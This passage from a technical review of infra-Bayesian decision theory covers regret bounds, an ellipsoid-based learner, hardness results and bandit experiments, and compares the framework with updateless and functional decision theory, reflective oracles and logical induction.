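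Liu and colleagues achieve √K regret against a more demanding benchmark, the value the learner could guarantee if the opponent were limited at each state to the policies it actually used there. If an opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, this value is 1, so the learner has to learn to exploit it to keep regret low. If the opponent shows tails in just one of 1,000 episodes, the value falls to 1/2, even though always showing heads would have won 99.9% of the time.

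Liu and colleagues also explain why earlier methods did no better than K^(2/3) regret. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. Its running average is still 0.99 at the end, so a learner that uses this average to decide whether to go there overestimates the reward throughout the last 10,000 episodes. Forgetting old data faster would shorten the delay but make the averages noisier. For one earlier algorithm, they prove that the best compromise still has K^(2/3) regret.

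The paper's algorithm keeps complete tables of future values, each with its own policy, and checks the tables for consistency from one step to the next. The number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate is still an open problem.

### Learning with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a special case of the linear problem. In this case, the set of actions and the set of outcomes are each a ball, and the rewards and constraints are linear, as in the dial example. They first give a simpler algorithm with a slower rate.

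The learner writes each action and its outcome together as a vector, here (1, *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂). The vectors that satisfy the true constraint lie in a subspace. A single outcome is too noisy to reveal this subspace, so the learner plays the same action for a block of *n* rounds and averages the results. It stores what it has learned as an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around 0 and stretches in the directions of the averages it has seen.

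1. For each action, the learner finds the outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid. These are its guess at what the adversary can produce.
2. If some action has no such outcomes, the learner plays that action for a block.
3. Otherwise, it calculates each action's worst reward among the guessed outcomes and plays the action for which this is highest.
4. After the block, it checks whether the vector for the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid. If not, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

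The guess is optimistic because it leaves out harmful outcomes that the adversary hasn't yet shown it can produce. Suppose the adversary keeps *y*₂ at 0 for a while. The learner tries *x* = 1, 0 and −1, and sees average outcomes close to (0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0). It now expects *y*₁ to be half of *x* and *y*₂ to be 0, so it plays *x* = 1 and earns about 0.5 per round, although the guarantee is only 0.07.

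If the adversary then pushes *y*₂ down to −0.87, the next average falls outside the ellipsoid, and the learner stretches the ellipsoid in a new direction. The learner still earns the guaranteed 0.07 in that block. It doesn't need to know in advance that *y*₂ can change, because it loses nothing by ignoring harm that never happens.

If a block causes no update, its average outcome is inside the ellipsoid, so its reward is at least as good as the learner's optimistic score. That score is at most about 1/√*n* below the true guaranteed value, because everything in the ellipsoid lies close to the true subspace. A block that causes an update may earn a low reward, but each update enlarges the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of updates grows only as log *n*.

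The total regret is about *n* log *n* + T/√*n*, and choosing *n* = T^(2/3) makes it grow as T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. With a billion rounds, this gives 1,000 blocks of a million rounds each. In the dial example, at most 175 of these blocks can cause updates, by the bound in the proof.

The faster algorithm replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a penalty that grows as an outcome moves away from what the learner has seen. It also checks the average after every round and ends the block early if the evidence is surprising enough. With these changes, the regret grows as √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a billion rounds, √T is about 32,000, compared with 1 million for T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with this improvement.

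To choose an action, the learner must find the maximum over actions of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints. The number of constraints does not depend on the problem's dimension, and a method by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems in polynomial time.

### Small changes that make learning hard

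Kosoy and Pathak also show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball. A point in a simplex is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The hard case therefore includes one of the most natural ways to describe a credal set, which is to place linear constraints on the probabilities of finitely many outcomes.

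The difficulty also depends on the shape of the action set. If the actions form a simplex and the outcomes form a ball, the learner needs to consider only the corners of the simplex and can run Exp3 on them. But if the actions form a more general shape with flat faces, the problem is again NP-hard. It is also NP-hard if both sets are balls but the constraints can include products of actions and outcomes, so that the effect of an outcome depends on the action.

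In all these cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis would struggle to find the action with the best guarantee. A fast method for that calculation would not always make learning easy, because Kosoy and Pathak construct another problem in which planning with a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. The forum post's guess that an efficient algorithm was missing only because nobody had got around to it was right for one useful special case, but an efficient algorithm for the general problem probably doesn't exist.

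### What must be true of the adversary

All the guarantees based on hypotheses require at least one hypothesis to be true of the adversary in every round. If the best hypothesis is only nearly true, the agent can suffer large losses.

In the two-action example, suppose A gives a reward 55% of the time and B 30%. Both hypotheses are then false. The A-hypothesis is right about B, and its minimum for A is only five percentage points too high. The B-hypothesis is wrong because it has B giving a reward at least half the time. The simple learner switches from A to B after about 4,000 rounds and plays B for the remaining 6,000, so it gets about 1,500 fewer rewards than if it had stayed with A. Exp3 would do better because its guarantee doesn't depend on either hypothesis.

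A designer can add broader hypotheses as a fallback, such as one that A pays at least half the time and B may do anything. That hypothesis is true here and guarantees 0.5, so a learner with low regret would have to average about 0.5. The evidence may still rule out every hypothesis on the list. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm discards hypotheses when the estimates are too far from them, but the regret bound does not cover what to do when none are left.

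The results also assume that a bad round doesn't make later rounds worse. The ellipsoid learner plays any action it knows nothing about, which is sensible for a dial it can turn back but would be reckless if one setting caused permanent damage. Low regret over many rounds would then offer little protection, and the learner would need another safeguard, such as the mentors that Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied.

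## Comparing the agent with agents built on other foundations

Some alternatives to an agent with a set of priors keep a single prior and change something else, such as how the agent models predictors or reasons about other agents. Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with conventional Bayesian agents on several small problems. They first gave the infra-Bayesian agent a set containing only one prior, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four bandit problems. The differences in the later tests therefore come from having more than one prior in the set.

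### Two arms with known limits

In one test, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities before every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per round, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than arm 1 would have paid. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can average 0.5 less per round than arm 2 would have paid.

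Each Bayesian agent in this test put all its probability on one corner of the permitted range, so it couldn't learn, because no evidence can move a probability of 1. Even so, arm 1 is the better choice at only one of the four corners (0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2). An agent with a uniform prior over the range expects average chances of 0.5 and 0.6, so it picks arm 2 too, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They rightly argue that the limits alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, but this matters little here because arm 2 has both the higher minimum and the higher maximum.

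They also defend the agent's refusal to switch to arm 1 however high its rewards are, since an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. Refusing to switch is too cautious over many rounds. Exp3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, would earn nearly 0.4 per round in the worst case and would also move towards arm 1 if that arm kept giving higher rewards.

### A trap behind the better arm

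In another test, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the 0.7 arm occasionally loses 1,000. The published results imply that this happens on 1% of pulls and that each run lasts 100 rounds. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is therefore worth an average of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 arm. In a safe world, the 0.3 arm is worth only 0.4 less per pull than the 0.7 arm.

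The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky and pick the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
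| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

A median regret of 9.6 corresponds to a single pull of the trapped arm, and 39.6 to pulling the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The Bayesian with the badly wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until it loses 1,000 and learns from the loss that the world is risky. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, barely helps. With the same wrong prior, its median regret is 595.2.

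The test includes only two Bayesian priors, which give a risky world a probability of 99% or 1%. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm yields more, it avoids that arm if its probability of a risky world is above 4%. At 4%, the arm's expected reward is 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3, the same as the other arm's. A single prior of 10% or 50% would therefore lead to nearly the same choices as the infra-Bayesian agent's, and nearly the same regret in both kinds of world.

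Caution adds about 40 to regret per run in a safe world, and ignoring the trap adds about 600 in a risky one, so caution gives lower average regret if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. When only 1% are risky, the Bayesian's average regret should be about 7, including its rare catastrophes, compared with about 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A narrower set of priors would avoid most of the regret from caution. If the designer could justify an upper limit of 3% on the probability of a risky world, the higher-reward arm would be worth at least 0.4, and a maximin agent would choose it.

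The experiment shows that a set of priors protects a designer who would otherwise have chosen a far too optimistic prior, but not that a set beats a sensible prior. The set would have more of an advantage if the agent faced many different decisions, because the least favourable prior changes from one decision to the next and no single prior is cautious about all of them.

### The Newcomb simulation

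Aryal and colleagues simulated Newcomb's problem and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The infra-Bayesian agent switched from taking both boxes to taking one when the predictor's accuracy passed 0.55, as it should. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including some cases that require randomising.

The program knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so an agent with a single prior can do the same calculation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the condition for an agent that treats its choice as evidence. Taking one box is better if

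(chance that the predictor expects two boxes, given that the agent takes two) − (the same chance, given that it takes one) > small prize / large prize

With accuracy *a* and prizes of 1 and 10, the left side is *a* − (1 − *a*) and the right side is 0.1, which gives the same threshold of 0.55.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble in environments that respond to the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents that learn a value for each action can converge in these environments only to ratifiable policies, meaning policies that still look best when the environment's response to them is held fixed. If the predictor has already predicted one box, taking both looks better by 1, so such a learner can't settle on taking one box, even with a perfect predictor.

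### One prior over whole policies

Updateless decision theory avoids this problem without using a set. It gives each hypothesis a probability, where a hypothesis says how the world responds to the agent's whole policy, and picks the policy with the highest total:

value of a policy = sum over hypotheses of (prior probability) × (expected utility of the policy under that hypothesis)

The agent then follows this policy whatever it observes. It takes one box, refuses the blackmailer who sends letters about termites, and pays in counterfactual mugging. It also earns 10 in the full-box version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the basic infra-Bayesian construction may earn only 1 if the predictor is perfect.

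The formula can also favour a random policy. Suppose an agent takes both boxes with probability *p* and the predictor expects this with probability *p*². The policy is worth *p* + 10(1 − *p*²), which peaks at 10.025 when *p* = 0.05. Always taking one box is worth 10.

On AXRP, Kosoy said that nobody had given updateless decision theory a formal mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The formula above is nonetheless complete for a small problem with a known predictor, but it lacks an account of how the agent would learn the hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism supplies one by building predictors out of ordinary environments. Kosoy said that in repeated pseudocausal problems, the agent's payoff converges to the updateless payoff if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis.

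Neither approach makes planning easy. With 20 possible observations and two actions after each, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies to compare.

### What the set adds

If updateless choice with a single prior already solves Newcomb's problem, using a set of priors adds nothing to that solution. The set helps when the designer can't describe part of the environment well enough to assign it a single prior.

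In one round of matching pennies, the agent gets 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Suppose an updateless agent thinks the opponent either shows heads 60% of the time, or reads the agent's policy and shows whichever side is less likely to match. If the agent gives the second hypothesis a probability below 1/6, its best policy is always to show heads, which earns 0.6 on average against the first opponent and 0 against the second. If the probability is above 1/6, its best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 0.5 on average against both. A maximin agent tosses the coin without having to assign these probabilities. A single prior is adequate here if the designer has good reason to choose a probability above 1/6 or good reason to choose one below it.

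An adequate prior is harder to find when the opponent has more computing power than the agent. On AXRP, the host asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions, and that the agent has to be able to compute it. A Bayesian agent is therefore certain that the world is simple enough for it to predict, which may be false.

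Suppose an opponent can run the agent's program and also controls a sequence of bits. Each round, it offers the agent a ticket for 0.49 that pays 1 if the next bit has the value the agent thinks more likely, then sets the bit to the other value. An agent that predicts the bits without considering its own purchases values every ticket at 0.5 or more, so it buys them all and always loses. If its prior includes the hypothesis that every ticket it buys will lose, it will eventually stop buying. But the opponent could then let cheap tickets win and expensive ones lose, and the designer can't list every such scheme in advance. An agent whose set of priors leaves the bits unconstrained declines all these tickets and loses nothing, but it also turns down good bets when the bits are harmless.

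Infra-Bayesian agents can reduce this disadvantage because they have a prior over hypotheses and don't start with Knightian uncertainty about everything. One hypothesis might be that the bits behave like fair coin tosses, and an agent can learn to rely on that hypothesis if the evidence keeps supporting it.

In simple cases, a partial hypothesis can give a useful guarantee while being much less detailed than a complete one. The learner with a dial in the previous section, for example, needed only one linear constraint. It is unknown whether an agent in an open-ended environment would need a partial hypothesis almost as detailed as a complete one.

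### Functional decision theory

An agent using functional decision theory considers what would follow if its decision procedure, viewed as a mathematical function, had a different output. Two calculators that compute the same sum without error must, as a matter of logic, give the same answer, even if neither affects the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) calls this link subjunctive dependence. An accurate prediction matches the agent's action for the same reason. When the agent considers a different output, it changes everything that depends on the function in this way and holds the rest fixed.

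In Newcomb's problem, when the agent considers the output "take one box", it supposes that both its action and an accurate prediction change to match, so it takes one box. Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence but not mere correlation. If a predictor relies only on age and school grades, the agent treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right hypotheses would also take both.

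A function has only one output for a given input, so to evaluate the alternatives, the agent has to reason about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. *Functional Decision Theory* accepts that its agents need such reasoning. The agent also has to know which parts of the world depend on its decision function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as the theory's biggest open problem, because no method existed for detecting these dependencies from raw data.

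A person with a correct diagram of the dependencies can work out the best output by hand. The theory doesn't protect the agent if the diagram or its probabilities are wrong, and an opponent could exploit this by pretending to run the same decision procedure. Infra-Bayesianism needs less information about the predictor, since its hypotheses specify only what follows from each prediction and when the agent's actions would contradict it.

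### Agents that have each other among their hypotheses

Reflective oracles are an answer to the grain of truth problem, which is to find a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. This problem was one of the reasons for using sets of priors.

Small classes can have this property. Wyeth and colleagues take an example from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who posed the problem in 1993. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set date, which may never come, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. After a defection, a player expects the other to keep defecting, so it does best to defect too. Before any defection, it does best to cooperate until shortly before it expects the other player to stop. Its best strategy is therefore always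 in the class. But the class covers only one known game and very few ways to play it.

A reflective oracle makes a much larger class possible. It takes a program, an input and a number *p*, and answers whether the program gives a certain output with probability above *p*. It always answers correctly unless the probability equals *p*, in which case it may answer at random.

This freedom to answer randomly prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output "heads" with probability above 1/2, then outputs heads if the answer is no and tails if it is yes. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed.

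An agent can use the oracle to compare the values of its actions, even when those values depend on other agents that use the same oracle. If two actions have equal value, the oracle selects one, possibly at random. This is how Bayesian agents playing repeated matching pennies can come to randomise, although a Bayesian never strictly needs to. Each agent can learn the other's probabilities but not the result of its random choice.

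Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian agents of this kind, playing a known repeated game, eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by switching strategy. In an unknown game, a Bayesian agent may avoid exploring because it expects exploration to be dangerous. The proof for unknown games therefore uses Thompson sampling, with each agent acting on one hypothesis for a while before drawing another.

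An equilibrium can be a bad outcome. For example, permanent defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The results also require all the agents to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. On AXRP, Kosoy called the approach fragile for the same reason.

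Exact ties are another weak point. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if nature adds a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies, ties almost never occur, so rational players don't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. The oracle construction avoids this result because it covers only games that programs can describe, and the oracle can adjust the agents' beliefs until the values are equal.

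*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), an earlier version of this work, describes its solution as purely theoretical. Computable approximations exist, but their accuracy at any moment is unknown, so it would be hard to rely on one against an opponent.

Infra-Bayesian agents don't need to have each other among their hypotheses. They can secure the maximin value of a two-player zero-sum game as long as their sets include what the other player can do. In 2021 Kosoy also conjectured, and expected to be able to prove, that in other games they would converge to rationalizable strategies, which are reasonable given some belief about similarly reasonable opponents.

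### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles to describe an agent whose hypotheses cover the whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about similar agents. The version for an unrestricted environment starts with a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior already favours it.

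The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *s*, the expected payoff is 3*s* for cooperating and 5 − 4*s* for defecting. An agent that treats its choice as evidence cooperates when *s* is above 5/7, so it cooperates with an exact copy, for which *s* is 1.

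A maximin agent defects if it holds the other player's action fixed, because defecting is always better by at least 1. If its hypotheses link the other player's action to its own policy, it can cooperate, sometimes more readily than the single-prior agent. If *s* lies between 0.5 and 1, cooperating guarantees 1.5, while defecting guarantees only 1 because the other player may be an exact copy. If *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, however, cooperating guarantees 0 and the agent defects.

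Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's prior gives the true universe some probability, the agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is approximately best given that agent's beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to the others. This makes cooperation possible where the usual theory predicts defection. But the result requires a stronger form of realizability than usual, because some hypothesis in the prior must correctly describe the agent as well as its environment.

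### Logical induction

Agents with limited computing power are also uncertain about mathematics. They might know exactly how a program works and still not know what it will output. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows.

Logical induction replaces this requirement with one that a program can meet. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited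 amount can make unlimited profits over time.

Suppose 70% of the statements in some easily recognised series are true, but the reasoner keeps pricing them at $0.50. A trader could buy a share of each and gain an average of $0.20 per share, so its total gain would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually rise towards $0.70. If finding the pattern takes more than polynomial time, the price may stay at $0.50.

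*Logical Induction* (2016) gives a computable algorithm that meets the criterion. The goal is beliefs that are approximately consistent at every stage, well calibrated, and extreme only where proof supports it. Garrabrant and colleagues add that logical inductors outpace the deductive process that supplies them with proofs and trust their own reasoning. These guarantees concern the long run, not the quality of the prices on any particular day.

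The logical induction criterion covers beliefs and not actions, so it is only a partial alternative to infra-Bayesianism. It doesn't specify how to act when facing a predictor, and it doesn't guarantee an agent any minimum reward. It limits the profits only of traders with polynomial-time strategies, so an opponent with more computing power might still make money from the reasoner indefinitely. The agent with a credal set avoids such losses by declining to trade at prices between its buying and selling prices, whereas a logical inductor buys and sells at a single price.

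In Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm, bettors in a simulated market back hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions, which is why the market can lead to a bound on lost reward. On AXRP, Kosoy proposed covering mathematics too by treating a computer that can run any program as part of the agent's environment. The agent would then learn about a calculation the same way it learns about anything else. Kosoy expected this to handle a version of counterfactual mugging in which a calculation replaces the coin toss.

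### Choosing between them

| Framework | Predictors | Opponents | Guarantee | Main assumption | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Links each policy to its prediction, if the problem is pseudocausal | Worst case within each hypothesis | A floor on expected utility, which a learner can approach over many rounds | At least one partial hypothesis is true | Feasible for small problems and some special cases, NP-hard for many others |
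| Updateless choice with one prior | Hypotheses describe responses to whole policies | Probabilities over their strategies | Highest expected utility according to the prior | The prior is adequate and includes the response to each policy | Feasible for small problems, but the number of policies grows exponentially |
| Functional decision theory | Traces what depends on the agent's decision function | Probabilities over their strategies | Best output if the dependencies are right | The agent knows the dependencies and can reason about impossible alternatives | By hand for small examples, with no general method |
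| Reflective oracles | Agents can learn each other's probabilities | Other agents are among the hypotheses | Approximate equilibrium in the long run | All agents share one oracle | Approximation with no known error at any stage |
| Logical induction | No rule for acting | Limits the profits of polynomial-time traders | Good beliefs about mathematics in the long run | None about opponents, but it needs a supply of proofs | Computable |

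A designer who knows how the predictor works, and can defend a prior over everything else that matters, should choose a policy under that single prior. This approach handles the transparent boxes and sacrifices nothing to guard against unlikely worst cases. If the designer is unsure about one number, as in the trap bandit, it is worth calculating the threshold at which the decision changes before adopting a set of priors, because a rough estimate of the number may be enough to make the decision.

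A set of priors is the better choice when the designer can state limits on what an opponent can do but can't list its strategies, and when falling below the floor would do much more harm than caution does. Kosoy and Pathak have an efficient learner for one case of this kind, so the designer should check whether the problem has a similar structure. The set needs to cover only what the opponent controls, and the designer can use ordinary probabilities for the rest.

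Reflective oracles and self-predicting agents are more useful for studying how ideal agents of equal ability would behave together than for building an agent. Functional decision theory can help a designer work out which copies or predictors of a program respond to a change in its code. Logical induction gives a standard for a system's beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished, but the designer would still need one of the other frameworks to turn those beliefs into actions.
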